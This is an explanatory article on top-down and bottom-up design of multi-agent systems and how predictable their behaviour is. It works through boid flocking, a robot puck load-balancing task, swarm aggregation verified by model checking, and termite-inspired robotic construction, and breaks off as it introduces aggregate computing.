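# Top-down and bottom-up design of multi-agent systems, and how far their behaviour can be predicted

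## The two ways of designing a multi-agent system, and what it means to predict one

A multi-agent system is a group of robots or programs that share an environment and affect one another, while each acts on its own information. Examples include swarms of small robots, sensor networks, cooperating software services, and groups of programs built on language models. Engineers choose multi-agent systems when the work spreads over more places than one machine can reach, or when a central computer would become a bottleneck and a single point of failure.

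Each member of a multi-agent system runs a program, and the group's behaviour results from how these programs interact. In top-down design, the designer starts with what the whole system must do and derives the members' programs from that. In bottom-up design, the designer starts with the members' programs and then determines what the whole system does.

### The basic terms, with a simulated flock as the example

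Computer animators of the 1980s who wanted a flock of birds on screen had to script the path of each bird, which was tedious and hard to do without collisions. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, gave every simulated bird, or "boid", the same three rules instead:

1. Steer away from nearby flockmates to avoid hitting them.
2. Match the speed and heading of nearby flockmates.
3. Move towards the centre of the nearby flockmates.

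Lecture notes such as Lawlor's *Boids* list the rules under their later, more familiar names: separation, alignment and cohesion. "Nearby" means within a sphere around the boid, and within that sphere, more distant flockmates have less influence. Boids that start close together soon fly in roughly the same direction at roughly the same speed. Small flocks merge into larger ones, and a large flock can split to pass an obstacle.

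Each boid is an agent, meaning a robot or program that senses, decides and acts on the information available to it. Jennings (2000), in *On agent-based software engineering*, adds that an agent has its own objectives and controls its own behaviour. An ordinary software object lacks that control, because it carries out whatever operation another part of the program calls.

The controller is the program or policy that determines what one agent does, given what it senses and remembers. A boid's controller consists of the three rules and a procedure for settling conflicts between them. Each rule produces a requested acceleration. The controller accepts requests in order of priority until the sum of their sizes reaches the boid's maximum acceleration, trimming the last request to fit. A boid about to hit something may therefore use all its available acceleration to avoid the collision and briefly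 stop steering towards the centre of the flock.

All three rules are local, meaning they use only what one agent can sense, remember or learn from agents within reach. Reynolds imposed this restriction deliberately. The software held the exact position of every boid, but he filtered out most of this information before a boid's rules could use it.

A global requirement is something the whole system must do or must never do. One example is that no two boids ever collide. Reynolds gives another that a film director might set, in which the flock must enter from the left at 2.3 seconds, turn upward at 3.5 and be out of the frame by 4.0. Nothing in the three rules ensures that the flock will follow this schedule.

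Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interaction between agents and is not written into any single agent's rules. The splitting of the flock is an example, since no rule mentions a flock or splitting. Each boid stays close to its own neighbours, so it does not follow the boids that went the other way round.

### Two directions and two problems

In *Top-down vs bottom-up methodologies in multi-agent system design*, Crespi, Galstyan and Lerman (2008) distinguish the two approaches by where the designer starts. A top-down designer first solves the problem as if every agent knew the state of the whole system, then decentralises the solution by replacing that global knowledge with communication. A bottom-up designer starts with the requirements and capabilities of the individual components, and the global behaviour emerges from their interactions with one another and with the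 environment.

A top-down designer starts by choosing the outcome, but doesn't yet know whether any set of local rules can produce it with the sensors and radios that the agents actually have. A bottom-up designer writes rules for those sensors and radios, so there is little doubt that the agents can carry them out, but the designer doesn't yet know what outcome the rules will produce.

Casadei, Damiani and colleagues (2024), in *Software Engineering for Collective Cyber-Physical Ecosystems*, give each difficulty a name. The local-to-global problem, also called the forward or prediction problem, is to determine what the group will do from what its members do. The global-to-local problem, also called the inverse or engineering problem, is to determine which local behaviours lead to a global outcome that someone wants. (Other authors write "micro-to-macro" and "macro-to-micro" for the same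 pair.)

Their statement of the first problem includes the condition that the prediction holds for a given behaviour of the environment. This condition matters because the same group can behave differently in different surroundings. In empty space, a flock of boids tends towards a steady state and becomes dull to watch, but among obstacles the same three rules produce intricate motion. Reynolds suspected that much of the apparent complexity of real flocks comes from the environment they fly through.

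The local-to-global problem is the easier of the two, because one can always run the system, or a simulation of it, and watch what happens. Casadei and colleagues call this the general solution wherever emergence makes it difficult to trace a group's behaviour back to its causes. Fromm, in *Ten Questions about Emergence*, also judges it simpler to go from agents to group than the reverse, though often slower because simulations take time.

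Global-to-local design has no such fallback. Several sets of rules may satisfy a requirement, or none may, and trying every possible set is feasible only in very small systems. Fromm's example is the one-dimensional cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell updates itself from its own state and its neighbours' states. With two states per cell and a rule that looks at three cells, there are 256 possible rules, few enough for a person to inspect each one. If the rule looks at five cells, the number rises to about 4.3 billion.

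A designer who solves the inverse problem still has to solve the forward one. The derivation relies on simplifying assumptions, and the designer has to find out whether the derived rules still work where those assumptions are only roughly true. Casadei and colleagues include this step in the sequence they describe, in which the designer declares the intended global behaviour, maps it to local behaviours by a formal technique, and then goes forward again to test and validate the result.

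### Four grades of predictability

Predictability here means how much anyone can say about the group's behaviour before the system runs, and it comes in grades. A run is one complete history of the system, and $R$ is the set of all runs that satisfy the global requirement. The examples in the table illustrate the form of each kind of statement.

| Grade | What one can state in advance | Example |
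|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Every possible run lies in $R$ | Whatever values the sensors start with, each one ends up holding its correct distance to the nearest exit |
| Probability | A run lies in $R$ with probability at least $p$ | With probability 0.95 or more, all the robots stand in one cluster within ten minutes |
| Average | Some quantity has the mean $m$ over all runs | On average, 30 of the 100 robots are carrying an object |
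| Simulation only | In $n$ trial runs, this is what happened | In 300 simulated flights, no two boids collided |

Guarantees about a system's behaviour come from proofs. Casadei and colleagues point to aggregate computing, a style of programming in which one program describes the behaviour of a whole network of devices. Its mathematical basis lets researchers prove that certain programs are self-stabilising, which roughly means that the network eventually settles on the right values. Such a proof covers every run that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't limit how long settling takes. If the devices keep moving, the values may never have time to settle.

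A prediction that gives only a probability of success allows for a known share of failures and doesn't describe how bad they are. An average is a weaker prediction still, because it doesn't show how much the results vary between runs. Suppose that 100 robots choose between two sites and that, on average, 50 go to the first. The swarm might divide evenly every time, or all 100 robots might go to the first site in half of the runs and to the second in the other half. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who needs robots at both sites.

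Simulation shows only what happened in the runs that somebody tried. If 300 independent simulated flights pass without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100 (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and even this limit holds only if real flights start and unfold as the simulated ones did. For some behaviour, simulation may still be the best method available. Fromm reports a definition under which a state of the group is weakly emergent if it follows from the states and rules of the parts but can be derived only by simulation. It is rarely obvious whether a given behaviour is weakly emergent in this sense. A shortcut may exist even if nobody has found one, although for some systems there are proofs that none exists.

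Reynolds's model is entirely deterministic once the starting positions are set, and he used a restartable random number generator so that he could repeat a run exactly. He still could not predict how a simulation would go from its rules and initial conditions. He liked this unpredictability, though less so when a deadline was near and he needed a flock to move in a particular way. Replaying a run is very useful for finding faults, but it does not show what a new starting position will lead to.

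Whether a system is predictable also depends on which of its features one wants to predict. Someone who has watched a few boid simulations can be fairly confident that the boids will soon be heading the same way, but to find out which boid will be in front at frame 900, they would have to run the simulation to that frame. Fromm thinks this is true of complex systems generally, and that one can often work out roughly what kinds of pattern will appear but not exactly when.

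Finally, all four grades describe a model. On real robots, wheels slip and radios lose messages, and a proof that leaves these out establishes its result only for idealized agents. Simulations have the same weakness. Roboticists call the difference between a controller's performance in simulation and on real robots the reality gap.

### Predictable and good are different things

Before he settled on local rules, Reynolds had his boids steer towards the centre of the entire flock. The result was quite regular but looked nothing like flocking, because the members of a widely scattered flock all converged on a single point at once. One method he tried for avoiding obstacles failed just as predictably. It surrounded each obstacle with a repelling force, and a boid that flew into it exactly head-on slowed down but never turned.

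By contrast, an early version of the controller took a weighted average of the accelerations produced by the rules, which Reynolds found worked "pretty well" under typical conditions. Near an obstacle, however, two accelerations could point in nearly opposite directions and cancel out, so the boid continued almost straight ahead and might hit the wall. Someone who watched only ordinary flights would have rated this controller highly. A consistent fault is usually easier to deal with than an occasional one like this, because it shows up in the first test and the designer can repair it or keep the system away from the conditions that cause it.

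Interaction between agents can produce poor group performance as readily as it produces flocking, so calling a behaviour "emergent" doesn't imply that it is good. *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (Casadei, 2023) notes that several authors use the term "negative collective intelligence" for a group that performs worse than one of its members would alone.

### Where the contrast comes from

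The top-down tradition belongs to the programming methods of the early 1970s. Floyd (2005), in *The Paradigms of Programming*, a reprint of a lecture from the late 1970s, describes structured programming as Dijkstra, Wirth, Parnas and others had formulated it. Its first phase is top-down design, or stepwise refinement, in which the programmer breaks a problem into a very small number of simpler subproblems. This works well in a conventional program, where the parts interact mainly at points the programmer chose.

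Bottom-up design draws more on robotics and biology. From the mid-1980s, researchers in behaviour-based robotics built robot controllers from simple reactions running in parallel, without a central plan. Researchers in swarm intelligence took their mechanisms from ants and bees. Casadei, following a standard 1999 book on the subject, describes swarm intelligence as the collective intelligence that emerges in groups of simple agents.

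Around 2000 the two traditions met in agent-oriented software engineering, a proposal to build large software systems in general out of agents. Jennings argued for this approach on the grounds that interactions in a complex system occur at unpredictable times, for unpredictable reasons and between unpredictable components. He considered it futile to try to analyse all the possibilities at design time, and thought it better to build components that can decide for themselves, while the system runs, when to interact and with whom.

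In the same article, Jennings also named two drawbacks of agent-based software, which Fromm quotes: the patterns and outcomes of the interactions are inherently unpredictable, and the strong possibility of emergent behaviour makes it extremely difficult to predict the whole system from its components. Both follow from the flexibility that he had recommended. Jennings acknowledged that his case was qualitative, because no measurements existed comparing agent-based software with the alternatives, and so he could not quantify how the gain compares with the loss.

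He did note that complex systems tend to consist of subsystems, and that interactions within a subsystem are typically at least ten times as frequent as those between subsystems, and more predictable. A designer can therefore treat the subsystems as almost independent, and much of the difficulty lies in the links between them.

Most real projects probably mix the two directions. A bottom-up designer nearly always has some purpose in mind, and a top-down designer eventually has to find out what the derived rules do. Reynolds produced flocking bottom-up, but he also needed the flocks to enter the picture on cue. To control their route from the top down, he added an urge to fly towards a target, which the animator's script moved along the desired path a little ahead of the flock.

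Fromm argues for combining the two directions systematically. The designer reasons down from the desired pattern to the roles and interactions that might produce it, simulates upward to see whether they do, then refines the design and repeats both steps. He admits that the details of this procedure for multi-agent systems are not yet clear. Automatic design combines the directions differently. A search program receives a global requirement, expressed as a score for the whole group's behaviour, and tries one controller after another in simulation to see what each does.

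## One task solved both ways

Crespi and colleagues compare top-down and bottom-up design on a small load-balancing problem for robots. An arena holds 20 red pucks and 80 green ones. Each robot displays either red or green, and all of them start out red. The global requirement is that the share of robots showing red should equal the share of pucks that are red. If robots collected pucks of the colour they displayed, meeting this requirement would divide them in proportion to the work.

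With $R$ red pucks and $G$ green ones, the target share is $\mu = R/(R+G)$, which is 0.2 here. (In one place the paper gives the target as $R/G$, which would be 0.25, but its equations imply $R/(R+G)$.) The robots aren't given $\mu$, so each one has to estimate it from the pucks it comes across.

### Top-down: centralise, distribute, calibrate

For the pucks, the top-down method takes three steps. First, the designer centralises the problem by writing the global requirement as an error that robots could minimise if they knew everything. The designer then distributes it by replacing each sum over the whole group with a sum over a robot's neighbours. Finally, the designer calibrates the result by tuning whatever the first two steps left unspecified.

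A minimal version of the calculation runs as follows. A colour is either red or green, which leaves nothing to adjust gradually, so let $x_i$ be the probability that robot $i$ shows red. If $\bar{x}$ is the average of these probabilities over all $N$ robots, a simple error function is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{x} - \mu)^2,$$

which is zero exactly when the expected share of red robots equals the target. Gradient descent reduces such an error by repeatedly moving each variable a little way in the direction in which the error falls fastest. The slope of $E$ with respect to $x_i$ is $(\bar{x} - \mu)/N$, the same for every robot, so they all make the same correction:

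$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - \eta(\bar{x} - \mu).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, a small positive number that includes the factor $1/N$. The robots all start at $x_i = 1$, which is 0.8 above the target. Each step multiplies the gap by $1 - \eta$, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the gap falls below 0.01 after 42 steps.

So far every robot needs $\bar{x}$, which depends on the whole group. The distribute step removes this need, but it can go wrong. Suppose an even number of robots stand in a ring and each can hear only its two neighbours. The most literal replacement for $\bar{x}$ is the average of the robot's own value and its two neighbours' values. For simplicity, let all the robots know that $\mu$ is 0.2.

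Now suppose that the robots' values alternate around the ring between slightly above 0.2 and slightly below it. A robot with a high value has two neighbours with low values, so the average of the three is below the target and the robot raises its value further. With $\eta = 0.1$, the differences from 0.2 double about every 21 steps until the low robots reach 0, the minimum. The high robots stop at 0.6, because the average of 0, 0.6 and 0 is 0.2. Half of the robots now show red with probability 0.6 and the other half never do, so the expected share of red is 0.3.

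Each robot followed an accurate local copy of a correct global rule, but the group still missed the target by 50%. Giving each robot's own value more than half the weight in the average fixes this, because the same differences then shrink. Weights like this one are natural parameters to calibrate, along with the step size and the communication range.

### Bottom-up: two states and a rate equation

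A robot in this task can drive around, detect pucks, remember the recent ones and change colour. Its bottom-up controller has two states, red and green. Let $m$ be the fraction of the pucks a robot remembers that are red. A green robot turns red at the rate $\varepsilon m$, meaning that in a short time $dt$ it does so with probability $\varepsilon m\,dt$. A red robot turns green at the rate $\varepsilon(1-m)$. A robot that remembers mostly green pucks therefore turns green at a higher rate than it turns red.

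Nothing in this controller mentions the group. To find out what the group does, let $n(t)$ be the expected share of robots showing red at time $t$, and let $\gamma$ be the average of $m$ over the robots. Green robots, a share $1-n$ of the group, turn red at the average rate $\varepsilon\gamma$, while red robots turn green at the average rate $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$. The share of red changes by the difference:

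$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \varepsilon\gamma(1-n) - \varepsilon(1-\gamma)n = \varepsilon(\gamma - n).$$

This is a macroscopic model, an equation for a group quantity that no longer refers to any individual robot. The solution is

$$n(t) = \gamma + (n_0 - \gamma)e^{-\varepsilon t}, \qquad \gamma = \mu + e^{-\alpha\tau M}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \mu\right).$$

The symbols are:

- $n_0$, the share of red robots at the start, which is 1 in this example
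- $\varepsilon$, the rate at which robots reconsider their colour
- $\mu$, the true share of red among the pucks
- $\gamma$, the share of red that the robots perceive on average, and also the share at which the group settles
- $\alpha$, the rate at which a robot encounters any given puck
- $\tau$, the length of time over which a robot remembers what it has seen
- $M$, the total number of pucks, here 100

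The product $\alpha\tau M$ is the average number of pucks in a robot's memory. If encounters happen at random and independently, the probability that a robot has none in memory is $e^{-\alpha\tau M}$. If it has at least one, its estimate is right on average, with expected value $\mu$. A robot with an empty memory treats the two colours as equally likely, so its estimate is one half. Averaging over both cases gives the formula for $\gamma$.

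| Pucks in memory, on average ($\alpha\tau M$) | Chance of an empty memory | Share of red at which the group settles ($\mu = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.202 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.241 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.310 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.382 |
| close to 0 | close to 100% | 0.5 |

Robots that observe too little therefore settle at one half whatever the mix of pucks. In the last row almost every robot has an empty memory, so each one is in effect tossing a coin. The group looks stable in this condition, and testing it only with equal numbers of red and green pucks would not reveal the problem, because one half is then the right answer.

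The designer can also use the formula to work out how many pucks the robots need to remember on average. The error in the final share is $e^{-\alpha\tau M}$ times the distance between $\mu$ and one half, which is never more than 0.5. Robots that remember four pucks on average therefore end up within 0.01 of the correct share for every possible mix. But the average depends on the number of pucks as well as on the robots. Suppose a group that remembers five pucks on average in the original arena is put in the same arena with 2 red pucks and 8 green ones. With the same mix and controller as before, its average memory falls to half a puck and it settles at 0.382.

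Changing the controller so that a robot with an empty memory keeps its present colour would remove this error. Only informed robots would then switch, and the group would settle at $\mu$, but more slowly. When the robots hold an average of half a puck in memory, only 39% of them are informed at any moment, so the group would approach the target at about 39% of its former pace. With no pucks in memory, the robots would stay red.

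$\varepsilon$ affects how quickly the group settles but not the share of red at which it settles. With five pucks in memory, the share of red falls from 1 to about 0.50 after a time of $1/\varepsilon$, to 0.24 after $3/\varepsilon$ and to 0.21 after $5/\varepsilon$. Individual robots keep changing colour even when the share has stopped changing. In every period of length $1/\varepsilon$, the number of colour changes is about a third of the number of robots, with equal numbers in each direction. If changing colour meant driving to another part of the arena, a designer would have to weigh the extra driving caused by a larger $\varepsilon$ against the faster response.

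The puck task is unusually easy to analyse this way because the switching rates are proportional to $m$, so the average behaviour of the group depends only on the average of $m$. A seemingly small change to the switching rule would make the group miss its target. If each robot always remembered exactly five pucks and, on reconsidering, adopted whichever colour it had seen more of, then with one puck in five red it would see three or more red ones only 6% of the time. The group would therefore settle at 6% red instead of the required 20%.

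### Why the two solutions coincide

Crespi and colleagues found that under certain assumptions about communication and the external environment, the two methods lead to very similar solutions. The reason becomes clear when the top-down robots lose their radios. A robot without neighbours has only its own value $x_i$ and its own estimate $m_i$ to work with, and the gradient step becomes

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - \eta(x_i - m_i) = (1-\eta)x_i + \eta m_i.$$

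One can read the right-hand side as a rule for the robot. At each step, the robot keeps its colour with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise chooses again, taking red with probability $m_i$. Under this rule, a green robot turns red with probability $\eta m_i$ per step, and a red robot turns green with probability $\eta(1-m_i)$. This is the bottom-up controller, except that $\eta$ is a probability per step and $\varepsilon$ is a rate per unit of time. When the steps are short, the group average obeys the same rate equation and settles at the same $\gamma$, with the same drift towards one half when the robots see too few pucks.

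The coincidence also depends on the environment. The mix of pucks has to stay constant long enough for $\mu$ to be a fixed target, and the pucks a robot meets have to be a fair sample of those in the arena. If all the red pucks lay in one corner, a robot's estimate would depend mostly on where it had been.

When the robots can communicate, the two solutions differ, and the top-down robots can do better. Suppose that each robot remembers half a puck on average and that ten robots within radio range share what they know. If they add up their counts of red and green pucks, their estimate draws on five pucks on average, and its expected value improves from 0.382 to 0.202, provided they haven't all seen the same pucks. If they average their ten estimates instead, the result varies less, but its expected value is still 0.382 because the average includes guesses of one half from robots with empty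 memories. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on which quantity the designer chooses to sum when replacing global sums with neighbourhood sums.

### Three criteria for choosing

Crespi and colleagues began this comparison in a 2005 paper, *Comparative analysis of top-down and bottom-up methodologies for multi-agent system design*, which introduces the two approaches as long-standing competitors in algorithmics and software engineering. In their 2008 article, they propose three criteria for deciding how and when to use each: specification, communication and noise, and guarantees.

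Top-down design needs a global requirement that someone can write down precisely. In the puck task, the requirement is a single number that the group should match. The designer turns it into an error function, and the rest of the derivation follows from that. If the request were for robots that "explore the building sensibly", the designer would have no error function to minimise.

Communication and noise determine how well the top-down method can replace global knowledge. If the robots can exchange messages reliably, the replacement can be close to global knowledge. If they can't, the top-down method's advantage shrinks, and in the puck task it disappears once the radios are off. The bottom-up controller doesn't rely on messages, and its model includes noisy observations from the start through the factor $e^{-\alpha\tau M}$.

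Crespi and colleagues hold that top-down design gives bounds on performance, whereas bottom-up design gives averages but no information about the worst case. If this is right in general, it is a strong reason to work top-down whenever failure would have serious consequences.

### What the bounds rest on

It is possible to prove a real bound for the puck task. Take the robots that exchange values with their neighbours, let all of them know $\mu$, and let each give its own value a weight $w$ of more than one half. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any robot's $x_i$ and the target. After one step, the largest distance is at most

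$$\bigl(1 - \eta(2w - 1)\bigr)D,$$

as long as $\eta$ is no greater than 1. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $w = 0.6$ the factor is 0.98, so every robot is within 0.01 of the target after at most 217 steps. The centralised version took 42. The bound holds whichever messages go missing, provided that a robot which misses a message uses its own value in place of the lost one. It is a guarantee for every run.

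The proof assumes that the target is fixed. In the centralised version with $\eta = 0.1$, if the share of red pucks rises by 0.001 at every step, the robots lag about 0.01 behind while the rise continues. A larger step size reduces the lag but also makes the robots react more strongly to errors in their estimates.

A more serious assumption is that the robots know $\mu$. If their estimates are wrong by at most $b$, then by the same argument the largest distance eventually falls to about $b/(2w-1)$ or less, which is five times $b$ when $w$ is 0.6. This would be useful if the robots had a sensor with a small known error. But in the arena they have to estimate $\mu$ from a sample of pucks, and the estimate can be badly wrong. A robot may meet only one puck in its whole memory period, find that it is red and estimate $\mu$ at 1, an error of 0.8. The bound is then 4, which places no restriction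 on a probability. So the guarantee holds for any pattern of lost messages, but an unlucky sample of pucks can make it useless.

Even with a perfect estimate, the bound applies to each robot's probability of showing red, whereas the requirement is about the colours actually shown. If ten robots each independently show red with probability 0.2, exactly two of them show red only about 30% of the time.

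Without communication, the top-down and bottom-up methods produce the same controller, so its worst case can't depend on which method the designer used. If the controller has no useful worst-case bound when designed bottom-up, designing it top-down doesn't provide one.

Crespi and colleagues point out that the rate equation gives only an average. This is a limitation of the equation, because someone who analyses the same controller robot by robot can also calculate probabilities. With random switching, though, no analysis can guarantee the outcome of every run, since there is always some chance, however small, that all the robots show red at once.

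To guarantee the number of red robots, the designer needs a controller that coordinates them. Suppose ten robots are numbered 1 to 10, all know that $\mu$ is 0.2, and each shows red if its number is at most $10\mu$. Robots 1 and 2 then show red in every run. This requires global knowledge of both the mix of pucks and the membership of the group. If robot 1 breaks down and nobody notices, only one of the nine working robots shows red, or 11%. Crespi and colleagues' distinction therefore accurately describes what the two methods usually deliver, but the bounds come from what the designer can justifiably assume about knowledge and communication, and working top-down doesn't provide either.

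### The comparison on two-centimetre robots

Small physical robots test the assumptions more severely than the puck comparison, which is a modelling exercise. *Top-Down vs Bottom-Up Model-Based Methodologies for Distributed Control* (Mermoud, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2014), a chapter from a 2010 robotics symposium, applies both methods to a task for a group of mobile robots 2 cm in size. The robots have to screen their environment for undesirable features and destroy or neutralise them. Robots of this size have very little room for sensors, computing power or batteries.

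Their top-down solution represents the system as a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. In the puck task, the graph would have one node for red and one for green, with an arrow in each direction and a switching rate on each arrow. To keep 20% of the robots at red, the rate from red to green has to be four times the rate from green to red. The sum of the two rates determines how fast the group reaches that split. A designer who knew the mix of pucks could calculate both rates in advance, and the robots would not need to look at any pucks.

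With many nodes, choosing good rates becomes a large numerical problem. Mermoud and colleagues solve theirs by direct optimisation, with methods such as linear and convex optimisation. In a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, so the designer can be sure of having found the optimum, but only for the graph.

This optimisation assumes, among other things, an infinite number of robots, perfect localisation and global communication, assumptions that Mermoud and colleagues call "very unrealistic". An infinite group can be divided between nodes in any proportion, but 20% of eight robots is 1.6 robots, and one robot more or less changes the result noticeably. A robot that can't determine its position may follow the rates for the wrong node, and one that can't communicate with the others can't directly measure how the group is distributed. Mermoud and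 colleagues then relax these assumptions for robots with scarce resources and explain how this affects the system's performance.

The bottom-up solution starts with models of the robots at several levels of abstraction. A detailed model might represent each robot's body and sensors, and a coarser one only its current state and its chances of changing to another. The coarser model is less accurate but much faster to run, which matters because the next stage is an evolutionary algorithm. This algorithm scores many versions of the controller, keeps the better ones, varies them and scores the results again. There is generally no proof that the resulting controller is the best available, but the models describe robots that exist, so the designer has fewer simplifying assumptions to relax afterwards.

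"Bottom-up" means something somewhat different here than in the puck task, where the designer wrote a plausible controller and then derived what the group would do. Here the search needs a score for the group's performance, so both methods start with a statement of what the whole system should achieve. The top-down method then optimises an idealised description of the group and fits it to the robots, while the bottom-up method builds models from the robots and optimises the controller inside those models.

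Mermoud and colleagues also compared the performance of the two solutions experimentally. The chapter's abstract does not give figures or indicate which performed better. Even if it did, a single task on one kind of robot would be weak evidence for preferring either approach in general.

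## Deriving local rules from a global requirement

The puck task suited top-down design because its requirement was a single number. Other tasks may require a swarm to gather within a certain time, a building to have a certain shape, every device in a network to hold a certain value, or messages to pass in a certain order. For each of these requirements, researchers have developed a method of deriving rules from it that individual agents can follow, though the methods vary greatly in how much of the work is automatic.

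### Property-driven design: a swarm that gathers in time

Brambilla, Pinciroli and colleagues (2012), in *Property-driven design for swarm robotics*, wanted an alternative to "code-and-fix", in which a developer writes a robot's behaviour, watches the swarm and keeps changing the behaviour until the swarm does the right thing. Their method has four phases:

1. State the properties that the swarm must have.
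2. Build a mathematical model of the swarm and improve it until it has those properties.
3. Implement the model in a physics simulation.
4. Put the controller on real robots.

If a later phase contradicts the model, the developer goes back and corrects it.

Their example is aggregation. Robots without a map start at random positions in an arena with two black spots, A and B, each large enough for the whole swarm. All the robots should end up on the same spot, and it doesn't matter which. Brambilla and colleagues write this requirement in PCTL*, a logic for statements about time and probability:

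$$P_{=?}\,\bigl[\,F^{\le 1000}\,(a = N \ \text{or}\ b = N)\,\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the number of robots, $a$ and $b$ are the numbers on each spot, and $F^{\le 1000}$ means "at some moment in the first 1,000 seconds". The whole expression denotes the probability that this happens. A second property requires that a complete cluster, once formed, lasts at least 10 seconds with probability at least 0.67.

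The model has three states for a robot (on A, on B or elsewhere) and tracks the number of robots in each. A wandering robot reaches spot A in one step with a probability equal to A's share of the arena's area. The model leaves out the robots' paths and collisions. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a model, then calculates the probability in the formula and repeats the calculation for different settings of the robots' rule.

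In the first design, a robot on a spot left it with the same probability at every step. Even the best setting gave poor results, and the second property failed. Brambilla and colleagues then borrowed an idea from research on cockroaches, which are more likely to stay where others have gathered. A robot that senses $s$ others now stays for another step with probability $p(s+1)$, up to a maximum of 1. (The paper's notation presents this as the probability of leaving, but the rule has the intended effect only if it is the probability of staying.)

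| Robots | Fixed rule, in the model | Neighbour rule, in the model | Neighbour rule, successes in 100 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 53 |
| 50 | 0.00009 | 0.25 | 2 |

A swarm of ten real robots gathered in time in all ten runs. This is encouraging, but a true success rate of about 75% would still produce ten successes in ten runs more than 5% of the time.

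The model greatly overestimated the performance of the larger swarms. Brambilla and colleagues attribute the gap to interference between robots, which spend time avoiding one another and block others when they stop on a spot. They lowered the probability of reaching a spot until the model gave 0.53 for 20 robots and 0.01 for 50. Since they chose the new values to match the simulations, the agreement doesn't test the corrected model. Predicting the result for 30 robots before simulating them would have tested it.

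For 20 robots, part of the gap may simply come from the probability the model used for reaching a given spot. That was 0.0625, but the areas printed in the paper, 0.78 and 19.63 square metres, imply 0.04. If the areas are right, the model overestimated the chance of finding a spot, even before accounting for robots getting in each other's way.

Judging by its formula, the neighbour rule could also make a run fail permanently. With 50 robots the best value of $p$ was 0.10, so a robot that senses nine others always stays. If both spots reach ten robots, and all the robots on a spot sense one another, neither group can ever break up.

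Brambilla and colleagues write that the step from model to code is "guided mainly by the ingenuity and expertise of the developer". Their model doesn't specify how a robot wanders, for instance, so the developer has to choose a way of wandering that keeps the model valid. People also proposed the neighbour rule rather than deriving it from the requirement, then used the model checker to evaluate it and find the best $p$. The method is top-down because the requirement comes first and every later phase has to satisfy it, but Brambilla and colleagues leave the problem of deriving individual behaviour from collective behaviour to future work.

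The prediction is therefore a probability that the model will succeed, and whether it holds for the robots is tested rather than proved. Brambilla, Brutschy and colleagues (2014) later presented the same four phases with two case studies, aggregation and foraging.

### Compiling a building into traffic rules

For one family of tasks, Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014), in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, automated the step from a global requirement to instructions for individual robots. Their robots carry foam bricks and climb over the unfinished structure to add them. The user supplies the shape of a building, and a program called a compiler translates this shape into directions that every robot receives before work starts. A robot doesn't know how many others there are or what they have done. It gets the information it needs from the bricks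 around it.

The compiler produces a map of the building seen from above. Each square gives the number of bricks that should eventually stand there, and arrows between neighbouring squares show the only direction in which robots may cross. Robots enter at a marked brick called the seed, follow the arrows, and leave at a square on the edge whose final height is one brick. The map doesn't specify which robot places which brick, or when.

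A robot with a brick checks three conditions at each square it reaches:

1. The stack here is below its planned height.
2. Every square with an arrow leading here is either higher than this one or finished.
3. Every square to which an arrow leads from here is level with this one, unless the planned heights differ by more than one brick, in which case robots never cross there.

If all three hold, the robot moves on to the next square and places its brick on the one it has just left.

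Suppose three squares in a row have planned heights 1, 2 and 1, and the first is the seed, already in place. The first robot crosses the seed, finds that the empty middle square meets all three conditions, and places a brick there. The second robot finds the middle square one brick short of its planned height, but the last square is still empty, so the third condition fails. It carries its brick on to the last square and places it there. The third robot finds the middle and last squares level and completes the middle stack. If the second robot had placed its brick in the middle, it would have left a two-brick drop, which no robot can climb down, and blocked the way out.

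Werfel and colleagues prove that robots following this rule complete the building correctly, however many of them take part. The main step is to show that work can't stall. Suppose the building is unfinished but no square allows another brick. Then every unfinished square is waiting for an unfinished neighbour. It can wait for a neighbour further along the arrows only if that neighbour is lower, and for one nearer the seed only if the two are level. Each step along a chain of waiting squares therefore leads either to a lower stack or, at the same height, backwards along the arrows. Because the arrows never form a loop, the chain can't return to a square it has already visited. It must end at a square that isn't waiting and so allows a brick, which contradicts the assumption.

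The guarantee covers the final shape but not the order of the work or how long it takes. It assumes that robots always know which square they are on, sense neighbouring heights correctly, place bricks where they intend to, and stay far enough apart not to change the same neighbourhood at once. They must also keep visiting every branch of the map. If they always turned left at a fork, the right-hand branch would stay unfinished even though robots could work there.

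The compiler rejects buildings that the robots couldn't construct. The robots can climb only one brick at a time, so a stack of three surrounded by flat ground is impossible without a staircase. They can't push a brick into a gap between two others, so each row must grow outwards from one starting point. They also can't carry bricks through some tall passages one brick wide, and a check before compilation can reject designs that contain them. Arches and roofs are impossible because the map has only one height for each square.

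The compiler tries directions for the arrows, backing up whenever it creates a loop or cuts off a square, until it either finds a valid map or shows that none exists for that seed. In the worst case, the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of squares, though Werfel and colleagues expect typical buildings to need far less.

Only the map is generated automatically. People worked out the three conditions and proved them correct once, and the robots use them for every building. The method solves the inverse problem by limiting what the user can request, but the user learns that a request is impossible before any robot moves.

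The hardware consisted of three robots and 48 bricks. In one endurance test, a single robot built the same three-brick staircase ten times in four hours. It succeeded in 27 of 30 brick placements. At that rate, about ten placements would fail in a building of 100 bricks. The experimenters corrected minor errors by hand. Six times they had to return the robot to the ground and reset it, for reasons including dust on a sensor and a fall from the structure. But three robots working together placed nine bricks without an error in a 23-minute recorded session.

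No robot waits for a particular other robot to do its share, so the rule still works when one breaks down or leaves. The Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* states that such a loss doesn't affect the other robots, but a robot that breaks down on a one-way path becomes an obstacle. Werfel and colleagues list complete breakdown among the rare but serious failures that their robots would need further abilities to handle.

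### One program for a whole network

In aggregate computing, every device runs the same network-wide program. *Engineering Resilient Collective Adaptive Systems by Self-Stabilisation* (Viroli, Audrito and colleagues, 2017) describes this as computation on fields. A field assigns a value to each device, such as the temperature at each sensor or the distance from each phone to the nearest exit. The program takes fields as input and produces another field.

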